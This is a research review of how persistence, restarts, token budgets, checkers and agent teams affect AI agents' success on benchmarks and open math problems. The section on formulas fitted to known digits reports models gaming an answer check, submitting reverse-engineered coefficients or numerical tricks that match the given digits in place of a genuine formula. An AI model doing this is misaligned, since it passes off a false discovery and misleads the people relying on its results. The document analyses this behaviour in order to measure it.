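When models received feedback from the harness that their first answer was wrong, they corrected between a sixth and a third of those answers. Feedback made by far the biggest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where models have no tools and can't test an answer. It also significantly raised eventual success on SWE-Bench Pro, but not on FrontierMath or TerminalBench. On the two benchmarks where it helped, successful runs with feedback used slightly more submissions than those without, so feedback seems to have kept models searching rather than just shortening the search.

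These figures overstate the benefit of persistence because each run is scored by its best submission. If each new answer had an independent 3% chance of being right, a run with twelve answers would succeed 31% of the time, even if the model couldn't tell which one was right. This is less of a problem with oracle feedback, because the run ends at the first right answer and the user knows to keep it, whereas a user without feedback has no way to choose among the twelve.

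McFadyen and colleagues left out the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam to limit guessing, and compared the automated marker with two stronger models. The marker had accepted only 1 of 2,186 wrong answers, so wrongly accepted answers explain very little of the gain. But it had also rejected 22 of 184 right answers. If a model reworded one of these and it passed, the study would have counted this as a gain from resubmitting. This probably didn't add much, because nearly all the marking errors came from 3 of the 20 questions checked.

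Scoring only the last submission removes this advantage, so it lowered success on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench. Resubmitting had raised the share of HealthBench runs with at least one good answer by 14.2 points, but a user who kept the last answer would not have seen all of that gain. In a small pilot, having a language model pick the best submitted answer recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

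SWE-Bench Pro was the exception, because models that reached a correct patch kept it. The last submission therefore scored as well as the best one and 12.7 points higher than the first, although nobody had told the agents whether they were right. This is the study's best evidence that models stop too soon. It also fits Cim and colleagues' finding that agents permanently broke a correct patch at a rate of only 1% to 8%. But neither condition limited the agent to one submission. An agent that knows it has only one may check its work more carefully first, and so gain less from being made to continue.

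Newer models tended to gain less from resubmitting on Humanity's Last Exam and TerminalBench, probably because more of their first answers were right. With six models, this is only a weak trend.

### Telling agents not to submit early

A harness can also instruct the agent from the start not to stop early. Xu and colleagues did this in a side experiment to AutoLab, running four models on its 25 tasks that don't need a graphics processor. They compared three harnesses: Terminus-2, which they used for their main results; the lightweight pi-mono; and a modified version of mini-swe-agent.

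Besides discouraging early submission, the modified version told the agent to keep optimising until it had used a meaningful share of its time or matched the reference solution. It also told the agent to test after every change and undo any that made things worse. The Terminus-2 scores below are calculated from the average for each type of task.

| Model | Terminus-2 | Modified mini-swe-agent | Change |
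|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.36 | 0.56 | +0.20 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.50 | 0.64 | +0.14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.41 | 0.54 | +0.13 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.40 | 0.37 | −0.03 |

Three of the four models improved a lot, but the harness and the instructions changed together. Nobody ran the new instructions in Terminus-2 or measured the original mini-swe-agent on the same tasks, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from persistence. The advice to test and undo changes could have helped an agent even if it didn't work for longer than before.

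GPT-5.4 did slightly worse with these instructions, which fits poorly with the view that models quit too soon. Xu and colleagues had attributed its low rank in AutoLab mainly to stopping early, so it should have benefited most. Its best score, 0.50, came in pi-mono, which had no such instructions. It may not have followed the instructions, or it may have worked longer without finding anything better.

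Xu and colleagues suggest that repeated trials help models that do poorly on the first attempt and add little for those that do well. The other three models' pi-mono scores, all between 0.21 and 0.27, fit this. Kimi fits less well because it had the highest Terminus-2 score of the four and still gained about as much as DeepSeek. Its gain over pi-mono was also expensive, since the average run cost $2.05 in the modified harness and $0.40 in pi-mono.

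### Requiring evidence before a run can end

A harness can prevent an agent from ending a run early, even if the agent ignores instructions to keep going. In *BABA-Bench*, all 87 of Gemini 3.7 Flash's incomplete runs ended before the action limit, so a higher limit would not have helped. A harness that checked for unfinished work could at least have sent the agent back to it.

Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, tested a harness of this kind. When the agent wants to finish, it has to submit a list that links each part of its answer to a recorded tool result. An ordinary program, not a language model, then checks the list. It confirms that:

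- no required part is missing
- each cited result exists and comes from a tool call that succeeded
- the result covers the right subject and dates
- repeating any calculation gives the value the agent claims

If a check fails, the agent receives the reason and has to continue.

Liu ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on made-up data tasks, such as looking up a value or comparing two periods. Half the runs started with the agent already having all the evidence it needed, and half started with some missing. The main analysis covers 66 runs of each kind per method.

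| What decides when the run ends | Stopped without support (of 66 incomplete starts) | Made to continue needlessly (of 66 complete starts) | Finished with support (of 132) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing controller | 40 | 0 | 92 |
| Language model that reads the whole run | 18 | 21 | 64 |
| Evidence check | 0 | 0 | 97 |

The check forbids premature stops, so the drop from 40 to zero in the first column is expected. The last column is more informative. Preventing those stops produced only five more supported answers, a gain of 3.8 percentage points with a confidence interval from 0 to 9.1.

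Judging from the figures, both methods finished all 66 runs that started with complete evidence. So among the runs that started with incomplete evidence, 31 succeeded with the evidence check and 26 with the controller. Most of the runs that the check kept from stopping too soon therefore never reached a supported answer. Each run allowed only four decisions and three further tool calls, so a larger allowance might have helped some of them succeed. The check used about 4,650 more tokens per run than the controller.

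Even so, ending without an answer is often better than inventing one, so the check is useful beyond the five extra successes. But it only works if someone can list in advance what a complete answer must contain, which is easy for a data query and much harder for a research problem. The check also doesn't verify that the tool results are true.

### Lifting the limit on runs that hit it

One way to test whether the budget is what ends a run is to remove it. *AGENT IN A BOTTLE* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a job with 2.6 to 5.6 million items, such as deciding whether each document in a set was written by a person or a language model. The agent had 10 hours and 5 million tokens. Both input and output counted toward the token limit, with output tokens counted double and cached input tokens at a tenth. Asking a large model about every item would have taken far more tokens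 than this, so the agent had to build something that used fewer, such as a small trained model. It could check at any time how much of its budget was left.

Ten models attempted each of three tasks twice. Of the 60 runs, 21 hit the token budget, and eight of those had not submitted the required answer file. Sonthalia and colleagues repeated those 21 runs from scratch, again telling the agent about the budget but no longer enforcing it. They replaced the original runs with the new ones and recalculated each model's average. The last column below compares the new average with the model's accuracy when asked about each item directly.

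| Model and task | Original average | Average with reruns | Share of the model's direct score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, spotting AI-written text (AUC) | 0.713 | 0.929 | over 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, spotting AI-written text (AUC) | 0.500 | 0.800 | about 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extracting product details (F1) | 0.184 | 0.386 | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, judging search results (F1) | 0.198 | 0.272 | about 49% |

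(F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed answers and wrong ones.)

GPT-5.6 Sol's gains probably came mostly from submitting an answer at all. It accounted for four of the eight runs with no completed file, and its original AUC of 0.500 is the score an agent gets for submitting nothing. In one run, it wrote that it should watch the budget, then started a script that labelled thousands of examples and used up the rest of the budget. Saving a rough answer early could have avoided a zero without any extra tokens.

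The reruns may also have done better by chance. Runs that hit the budget tended to be bad ones, so repeating them would probably have raised the average even with the limit in place. Resuming the original runs from where they stopped would have been a cleaner test.

Lifting the limit changed little overall. Before the reruns, 48 of the 60 runs scored clearly below the same model asked directly, and afterwards 47 did.

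The other 39 runs ended because the agent declared the job complete, and nobody made those agents continue. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite opened one input file, received the first 49 lines with a warning that there were more, and treated those lines as the whole job. It submitted 49 answers with nearly 4.95 million tokens left. Telling it to keep working might not have helped, since by its count the job was finished, but a program that counted the answers would have caught the mistake at once. Claude Sonnet 5's problem was harder to detect because its answers were complete but poor. In both its runs on product details, it gave the whole job to a small model that it hadn't trained for the task.

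### What a checker changes

The formula at the start of this section assumes that every run continues. Now suppose that a run continues only when a checker rejects its answer, and that the checker rejects a share d of wrong answers and a share r of right ones. The change in the success rate becomes

$$(1-p)\,d\,a - p\,r\,b.$$

With a perfect checker (d = 1, r = 0), only wrong answers are continued, so continuing can't lower the success rate. Suppose 80% of first answers are right, and continuing fixes 10% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones. Making every run continue lowers the success rate by 2 points, while using a perfect checker raises it by 2. The gain would be only 0.2 points if the checker made errors at about the rates of the language model in Liu's test, which accepted 18 of 66 incomplete runs and rejected 21 of 66 complete ones. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*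 (2025) reported that a high-quality checker substantially increased the gains from extra computation for an earlier generation of models.

Continuing helps most on tasks where the agent can test its own work and keep its best version, mostly programming and optimisation. SWE-Bench Pro is the clearest case. Even on these tasks, an agent can discard a good result. In AutoLab's flash attention task, Qwen 3.6 Plus discarded a faster version than the one it submitted because it wrongly judged that the faster version broke the rules. A harness could prevent this by saving the best version that passes the tests.

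On questions with short answers, such as those in Humanity's Last Exam, making a model continue helps mainly when something outside the model can check each attempt. McFadyen and colleagues point out that such checks are realistic for code and formal proofs but less so for open-ended expert questions. Continuing is riskiest for work like medical advice, where reliable checks are hardest to get.

A checker keeps a model from discarding a right answer, but it doesn't give the model new ideas. Zhang and colleagues gave agents a search tool that was permanently broken. The agents already identified its results as useless, and taking twice as many actions only produced more of them. With a perfect checker, continuing on a hard problem risks only wasted tokens, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how often the model still finds something new to try.

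## One long run or several fresh starts

An operator with 10 million tokens can use them all in one run or split them among ten independent runs of 1 million each. The single run can build on its earlier work, while ten fresh starts give the model more chances to pick a good approach. The better choice depends mainly on how the hazard, the rate at which still-unsolved runs reach a solution, changes during a run.

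### When splitting a budget pays

Suppose that the model never quits and that its solving hazard is a constant h. One run of B tokens succeeds with probability 1 − exp(−hB). A run of B/10 tokens fails with probability exp(−hB/10), so the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

$$1 - \left(e^{-hB/10}\right)^{10} = 1 - e^{-hB}.$$

Splitting the budget changes nothing in this case. If the hazard varies, let H(t) be its total up to token t. One run then succeeds with probability 1 − exp(−H(B)), and k runs succeed with probability

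$$1 - e^{-k\,H(B/k)}.$$

Splitting therefore helps if the hazard falls during a run and hurts if it rises. The table shows some invented examples with a budget of 10 million tokens.

| What happens in each run | One run of 10M | Ten runs of 1M |
|---|---|---|
| Solves at a steady rate of 0.2 per million tokens | 86.5% | 86.5% |
| Same rate, but only after 0.5M tokens of start-up work | 85.0% | 63.2% |
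| 30% chance of a good idea, which then succeeds at a rate of 1 per million; otherwise stuck | 30.0% | 87.8% |
| Solves at a rate of 0.2 per million, quits at a rate of 0.8 | 20.0% | 74.1% |

Each run has to repeat the start-up work, such as reading a large project or installing software. With ten runs, this uses up half the budget here. In the third row, runs with a good idea finish early and the rest never succeed, so only a fresh start can help.

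In the last row, the two approaches have equal budgets but use different numbers of tokens. The single run typically ends after about 1 million tokens, while the ten runs use about 6.3 million between them. Splitting the budget works better here because it restarts the model after it quits.

A falling hazard across a whole benchmark doesn't show that restarts would help. The hazard may fall only because the remaining problems are harder, and they would be just as hard for a fresh run.

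### Finding an idea and carrying it out

Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026), in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, separate the search for a workable strategy from the work of completing it. They divide a run into blocks of 200,000 output tokens. If α is the chance of finding a strategy in any block and ε(ℓ) is the chance of completing it within ℓ blocks, a run of K blocks succeeds with probability

$$s(K) = \alpha\sum_{j=1}^{K} (1-\alpha)^{K-j}\,\varepsilon(j),$$

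where j is the number of blocks left when the model finds the strategy, counting the block in which it finds it.

If the model always completes a strategy in the block where it finds it, splitting the budget makes no difference. If some strategies never work out and extra time doesn't help, the shortest runs are best. If completion can take more than one block and good strategies are very rare, one long run is best.

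For example, suppose α is 5%, completing a strategy always takes two blocks, and the budget is eight blocks. One long run has seven useful chances to find the strategy and succeeds 30% of the time. Four runs of two blocks have four useful chances and succeed 19% of the time, and eight runs of one block never succeed.

Hasan and colleagues tested four models on 57 olympiad proof problems, with three long runs per problem. After each block, they compared continuing the same run for one more block with starting a fresh run for one block. For Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, restarting solved the problem in about nine more of the 171 runs per comparison. For the other three models, the difference was about one run or less, with restarting slightly ahead for GPT-5.5 and continuing slightly ahead for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8.

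Quitting probably explains much of Muse's result. The harness let a model stop once two consecutive reviews of its own proof found no gap, and 38 of Muse's 171 runs stopped this way without producing a valid proof. Continuing gained nothing in those cases because the run had already ended.

In another test, runs that had failed after three blocks got one more block, either with no help or with a hint of at most 25 words describing a strategy. For comparison, other runs on the same problems got the hint at the start and had only one block.

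| Model | Solved with no hint | Solved with a late hint | Solved with a hint from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 1 of 71 | 17 of 71 | 34 of 71 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 of 45 | 29 of 45 | 30 of 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 of 48 | 20 of 48 | 20 of 48 |

A new idea would evidently have helped many of these runs more than extra tokens. For the GPT models and Opus, the hint worked about as well after 600,000 tokens of failed work as at the start, so the earlier work wasn't hindering them. For Muse, the hint worked only half as often after the failed work, which is another reason to restart that model.

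Splitting can also change how a model works if the prompt announces the budget, as it did here. In its first block, Muse solved 27.0% of problems when it had only that block and 34.8% when it had two. Hasan and colleagues didn't test whether the announcement caused the difference.

### Ten runs against one

McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter ones at the same total budget. For the shorter runs, they reused ten recorded runs of each task, cut each off at a tenth of the budget, and counted the task as solved if any of them had submitted a correct answer by then.

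| Benchmark | Total budget (tokens) | One run | Ten runs | Budget at which ten runs overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 10M | 0.501 | 0.784 | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5M | 0.417 | 0.606 | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 10M | 0.657 | 0.720 | 5M to 10M |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30M | 0.673 | 0.701 | 23M to 30M |
| FrontierMath | 10M | 0.625 | 0.653 | 9M to 10M |

On the two benchmarks where splitting helps even with a small token budget, the model answers questions without tools, so a fresh start repeats little work. On the other three, an agent has to explore a project or run calculations, and one long run does better unless each of the shorter runs gets at least about 500,000 tokens.

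These gains also partly reflect early quitting. Most single runs without feedback ended before using their full budget because the model kept repeating an answer. A fairer test of persistence would start a new run whenever the previous one quit, until the tokens ran out.

Newer models tended to gain less from splitting on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath at the full budget, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten runs than with one, and Opus 4.6 also did worse on TerminalBench. McFadyen and colleagues take this to mean that newer models benefit more from a long run. That is plausible, but there were only six models, and FrontierMath had only twelve tasks, so its average gain of 2.8 points amounts to a third of a task. Newer models also solve more tasks in one run, so the other nine runs have fewer left to solve.

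### What a fresh start loses and gains

A model that answers again in the same conversation tends to stay close to its first answer. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) compared independent answers with answers given in sequence, where the model could see its earlier attempts. The independent answers did better in mathematics and programming, even when both methods used the same rule to pick a final answer.

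Adding as many as 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code to the prompt made no difference to accuracy, so the prompt's length wasn't to blame. Instead, the models thought much less once the prompt included an earlier answer, averaging under 2,000 thinking tokens per answer late in some chains. On one problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro submitted the same program as its fifth, seventh and eighth answers, although it was told each time that the program had failed a test.

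Gu and colleagues matched the two methods by number of answers rather than tokens, so the chains also used less computation. The models date from 2025. Still, the result suggests that models often put less effort into a second attempt in the same conversation than into a fresh one.

*LLM4LLM* (2026) describes a similar case in which an agent was speeding up a program for a graphics processor. Without restarts, the agent kept returning to one narrow idea and never got the runtime below 8.01 milliseconds. With restarts, it found a broader idea and reached 1.42 milliseconds. The new attempt started with a short list of constraints learned earlier, but not the old plan.

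Keeping some of the old work can help more than the restart itself. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026), a warning system stopped coding runs that looked likely to fail. Restarting them from scratch raised Qwen3.6-27B's success rate only from 66.6% to 66.8%. Letting the model inspect the old edits after restarting, and use or discard them, raised it to 71.8%.

Whether it is better to restart or resume also depends on when the failure happens. In *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026), restarted agents completed 112 of 120 goals after early failures, while resumed agents completed 91. After late failures, resuming used less energy per completed goal because a restart had to repeat most of the work.

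Restarting every run at a fixed point is risky. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) tested restarts on 30 runs that its measurements had marked as worth restarting. Fresh runs with the remaining budget succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing. But restarting every run at step 10 would have lowered the overall success rate by 7 points, partly because it would have discarded runs that were going to succeed.

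Computer scientists studied this problem long before language models. Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman showed that a schedule of mostly short runs and occasional long ones takes, on average, at most a logarithmic factor longer than the best fixed cut-off, even if nobody knows how run lengths vary. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) points out that this result doesn't guarantee that restarts help under a finite budget.

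### Picking the right run

The comparisons between one run and ten use pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k runs solves it. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

This success rate applies only if the user can tell which run is right. A user who picks one at random succeeds with probability p, however many runs there are. For that user, splitting a fixed budget if anything lowers the chance of success, because a shorter run is less likely to succeed than a long one.

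Self-consistency, a voting method from 2022, gets around this by sampling several answers and returning the most common. It works well when the right answer is the most common one, which is less likely on hard problems. If 20% of runs give the right answer and 30% give the same wrong one, more runs make the vote more likely to return the wrong answer.

*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) studied repeated sampling on a larger scale. The share of problems with at least one correct sample kept rising as samples were added, while results from voting and from models trained to score answers levelled off, according to *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026).

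Even with a perfect checker, hard problems can take a large number of runs. To have a 50% chance of at least one success, a model needs about 69 runs if each has a 1% chance of succeeding, and 693 if each has a 0.1% chance. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) notes that once the easy problems are solved, solving each additional one often takes exponentially more computation.

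Yang and colleagues measured how often models fail to choose a correct answer they have already written. Five models each wrote three programs for each of 100 programming tasks, making 500 sets. At least one program was correct in 457 sets. When the same model then read its three programs and chose one, it submitted a correct program for only 376 sets, fewer than the models managed with a single attempt. Running the programs on the example inputs that came with each task, and submitting the one that passed the most, produced a correct submission for 453 sets.

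Most of the model's losses came from returning no usable choice. Submitting the first available program in those cases would have raised its total to 437. Poor judgement also caused some losses, especially in mathematics, where there were no examples to run. Qwen3-Next-80B had a correct answer among its candidates on 38 of 60 problems but submitted one on only 30.

This makes the large gain on HealthBench the least useful of the five, since a patient can't tell which of ten medical answers is best. The automated marker's scores were also noisy, and counting a task as solved when any of ten runs scores well favours errors that raise the score. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel out because they raised scores about as often as they lowered them, but that holds for an average, not for the best of ten runs.

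### Teams of agents

Independent runs repeat each other's work and can't use each other's discoveries, whereas a team of agents divides the job. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) tested teams in which a lead agent gave subtasks to workers and combined their results. The main test was ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks in which agents rebuild a program from its documentation and a working copy whose code they can't read.

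The table gives average results for teams whose lead waited for the workers to report. GPT-5.6 Sol is the strongest and most expensive of the three OpenAI models in the main test, and Luna is the cheapest.

| Agents | Score | Cost per task | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol alone | 0.577 | $0.38 | 2.5 |
| Sol team, workers used at every stage | 0.631 | $2.29 | 9.5 |
| Sol team, workers used for planning only | 0.634 | $1.12 | 4.7 |
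| Sol lead, Luna workers for planning only | 0.601 | $0.40 | 3.7 |
| Sol lead, Luna workers writing code | 0.564 | $0.43 | 3.5 |

Planning was the best use of workers because it involved running the original program to find out what it does, and workers could explore different features at the same time. Cheap workers did this well enough to help, but they lowered the score when they wrote the code. With 16 Luna planners, a Sol lead came within 1.4 points of an all-Sol team at 70% lower cost, though that result comes from a single round of tests.

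The workers shared their findings mainly through the lead. When Samway and colleagues let agents message each other directly, workers sent each other less than one message per task on average. Messaging didn't improve the Sol teams' scores, and it lowered all-Luna teams' scores by 4 to 7 points.

Gains were generally smaller on harder tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely delegated to a team, while Claude Haiku 4.5 delegated readily but scored no better than it did alone, at about twice the cost.

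The comparison also doesn't show that a team beats other ways of spending the same money, and Samway and colleagues didn't test two of them. For the price of the planning-only Sol team, an operator could run Sol alone about three times and keep the version that best matches the original program. An operator could also tell Sol to keep exploring, which might help because Sol alone made only about 22 tool calls per task.

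## What long runs achieve on open-ended problems

When a run fails on an unsolved problem, nobody can say how close it came to an answer. Successes are easier to interpret. If a model settles a conjecture after 15 hours, we know it can settle it, but not whether it needed the 15 hours or whether a less persistent run would have failed. Finding out requires running the same model on the same problem with different budgets, and very few people have published such results.

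### Rebuilding whole programs

MirrorCode, a benchmark from METR and the research group Epoch AI, allows some of the longest runs of any coding test. An agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The new version must produce exactly the same output as the original on a set of tests, some of which the agent never sees. The problems are long, but they have already been solved, and the agent can check much of its own work.

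According to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, many software benchmarks cap spending at $1 to $10 per task. In the original MirrorCode study, attempts at all but the largest programs could use up to 1 billion tokens, with no time limit. The current leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens and seven days.

Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. The best versions failed one of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI believes the job would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks without AI. A $10 limit would have stopped the run after 4% of its spending, so a test with an ordinary budget would almost certainly have recorded a failure.

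Another run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. That is 33 times as long as the gotree run but only 10 times as expensive, so a run's length is a poor guide to its cost. Long runs don't necessarily succeed, either. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 led the benchmark with 56%, but every model failed the most complex tasks.

MirrorCode is better evidence about differences between models than about the effect of token budgets. Clark (2026) quotes the developers' estimate that leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30%. AISI cites the benchmark in support of larger budgets because a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not, but that comparison changes both the model and the number of tokens used. The leaderboard can't separate the two effects either, because every model gets the same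 budget.

Models have probably also seen the source code of many of these programs in training. Agents rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed to rebuild some they seemed to have memorised, so memorisation can't explain all the results. Epoch AI accepts that it may still have helped.

### Unsolved problems at $300 an attempt

The most useful data on budgets for research mathematics also comes from Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 unsolved problems for it, all posed by Paul Erdős, that he considered important and difficult. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. Five models each made one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

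A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, disproving one conjecture in 15 hours for $218 and proving another in 16 hours for $247. The other 338 attempts by the five models all ran out of budget. In many of the agent studies covered earlier, by contrast, most failed runs ended with budget left.

A model may run out of budget after finding a proof but before it finishes writing the proof in Lean, so running out doesn't show that the model was still making progress. Writing a proof in Lean can be a huge job. When an OpenAI model disproved another Erdős conjecture, its written proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's standard library lacked a deep result that the proof relied on.

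Epoch AI then tried the same version of Astra with larger budgets, more attempts and changes to the agent's setup. Astra solved three more problems.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

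All four solutions to the three additional problems cost more than $300, so the original limit would have ended those runs before they succeeded. Since the model was the same throughout, this is good evidence that the budget caused some of its failures. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the agent's setup also changed and Astra had more attempts.

The costs also suggest that long runs suited these problems better than repeated short ones. Five $300 attempts cost as much as one $1,500 attempt. Judging by the table, the short attempts would solve problems 74 and 126, which Astra solved every time, but would probably miss the other three. A $1,500 attempt would have a reasonable chance at all five.

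Most of the list remained unsolved even with the larger budgets. Astra failed in all 172 attempts at the other 63 problems. It may be able to solve a few of these, since a model with a one-in-three chance per attempt would fail three times in a row 30% of the time. But total spending rose from about $20,000 for the benchmark run to more than $220,000 across all attempts, while the number of solved problems rose only from two to five.

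### Discoveries in short runs

Models sometimes find new results without a long run. On HorizonMath, the benchmark of mostly unsolved problems, models generally had one attempt per problem, yet GPT-5.4 Pro found three results new to mathematics. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its maximum effort setting, solved the same three problems and three more, and experts checked all six.

Two of the results improved on published records. In one problem, the goal is to slide 128 thin triangles, each with a fixed slope, so that they overlap to cover the smallest possible area. The best earlier arrangement, from Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system, covered 0.1148 units. GPT-5.4 Pro found one that covers 0.1091, which is 4.9% less.

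The other record concerns Ramsey numbers. R(k, k) is the smallest number of people at a party that guarantees either k mutual acquaintances or k mutual strangers. Mathematicians don't know how fast it grows, but they can prove bounds of the form

$$R(k,k) \le c^{\,k+o(k)},$$

where o(k) is a term that becomes negligible compared with k. A smaller c is a stronger result. GPT-5.4 Pro lowered c from 3.7992 to 3.6961.

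The remaining four results are exact formulas for quantities that people could previously only calculate numerically. GPT-5.4 Pro found one for an integral from a physics calculation:

$$I_0 = \frac{\Gamma(1/4)^2}{8\sqrt{\pi}} + \frac{\Gamma(3/4)^2}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 1.77425,$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The formula agrees with the numerical value to 140 digits.

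Wang, Motwani and colleagues report token counts for these attempts but not dollar costs. GPT-5.6 Sol's 13 successful runs averaged 18,400 output tokens. Seven of them were on problems that people had already solved. The other six were discoveries, and they averaged at most about 40,000 output tokens, a limit that assumes the first seven used none. Over the whole benchmark, Sol wrote about 4.2 million output tokens, or 700,000 per discovery.

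Token counts can miss much of the search, though. For the triangle problem, GPT-5.4 Pro submitted a program instead of a list of positions. The program tries five starting arrangements, keeps the best, and adjusts it in smaller and smaller steps. Much of the trial and error therefore happened after the model had stopped writing and used no tokens.

The experiment doesn't show whether more persistence would have produced more discoveries. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 Pro a second attempt only at problems it had already solved, to see whether it could improve its answer.

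### Formulas fitted to the known digits

Persistence on an open problem can also produce a false discovery. When a HorizonMath problem asks for a formula, the prompt gives up to the first five digits of the answer. A model can try thousands of combinations of constants until one matches those digits by chance.

A rough calculation shows how easily this can happen. Suppose that a wrong formula has a chance of about 10⁻ᵈ of matching d digits. After N tries, the expected number of false matches is

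$$N \times 10^{-d}.$$

A program that tries a million formulas should find about 10 that match five digits, but practically none that match the 20 digits HorizonMath usually checks.

A submission can match the number without giving a formula for it, either by calculating it numerically or by using coefficients chosen to reproduce the digits. The language model that screens submissions therefore rejects numerical integration, root-finding, stored digits and coefficients that look reverse-engineered. One rejected answer took a standard function and added π/104 to correct the difference. Another used the coefficients 11/146 and 1/1,813,961 without any reason for them.

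The last column below is calculated from the counts that Wang and colleagues report, out of 113 problems.

| Model | Accepted | Right number, but rejected | Score if both counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, extra-high effort | 10 | 50 | 53% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 8 | 43 | 45% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 13 | 16 | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 13 | 14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 10 | 12% |

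Without this screening, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex would appear to have solved more than half of a set of mostly unsolved problems. Codex is a coding harness, and running code probably makes it easier to calculate extra digits and fit a formula to them. But the two Sol entries also used different effort settings, so the harness may not explain the whole difference.

Many of the rejected answers still had some value, such as a program that accurately calculates an integral when the problem required a formula. The checker can also accept wrong answers and reject correct ones. Matching 20 digits is strong evidence that a formula is correct, but not proof.

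### OpenAI's October 2026 release

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model on 372 open problems, the largest set of AI results on such problems so far. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

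Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. The full solutions number about 234, or 6% of the problems it attempted. OpenAI withdrew three papers because of errors within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), and Leech and colleagues count 14 others that needed repairs.

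The only spending figure in OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* is that the average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chatbot service. Leech and colleagues convert this to 1 million to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000, and stress that the estimate is very rough.

An average of three hours could come from 372 runs of fairly similar length, or from many short runs and a few very long ones. OpenAI says it didn't use its standard method for at least one major result. In that 199-page paper, the model proved that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues infer that this proof took much more computation.

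OpenAI's release shows that a model can solve hundreds of research problems without a person telling it to try again, but it reveals little about how persistent the model is. An agent working from one prompt may try and abandon dozens of approaches before it finds a proof, or its first idea may work. OpenAI published ten prompts and ten summaries of the model's reasoning, far too few to tell which is typical.

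OpenAI published the number of problems attempted but not how the runs ended on the roughly 3,600 problems without a published result, so outsiders can't tell whether the model usually stopped by itself or most runs hit a limit. A harness that made the model continue might produce more solutions in the first case, and a larger budget might in the second.

### Counting the failures

The cost of a successful run can make research by AI look much cheaper than it is. In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results by an internal version of Astra. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* estimates that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost about $2,000 in total, or $200 each.

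OpenAI researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had also tried other major problems without success, but eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many. theHigherGeometer (2026) repeated a rumour on a forum for mathematicians that OpenAI had attempted about 500 problems.

The table compares the cost of a successful run with the cost per success when failures are included. The last column is calculated from the published figures, assuming for OpenAI that an unsolved problem cost as much as a solved one.

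| Attempts | Cost of a successful run | Cost per solved problem, with failures |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Erdős, benchmark run by Astra | $218 and $247 | about $10,000 |
| FrontierMath Erdős, all attempts by Astra | $47 to $1,384 | about $44,000 |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | about $200 on average | about $10,000, if the rumour is right |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | about 3 hours of ChatGPT Pro | about 32 hours, counting partial results |

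The assumption about OpenAI's failures could be badly wrong. Failed runs use more tokens than successful ones if the model keeps going until its budget runs out, and may use fewer if it gives up early. A laboratory could settle this by publishing the token counts of its failed runs, even without the transcripts.

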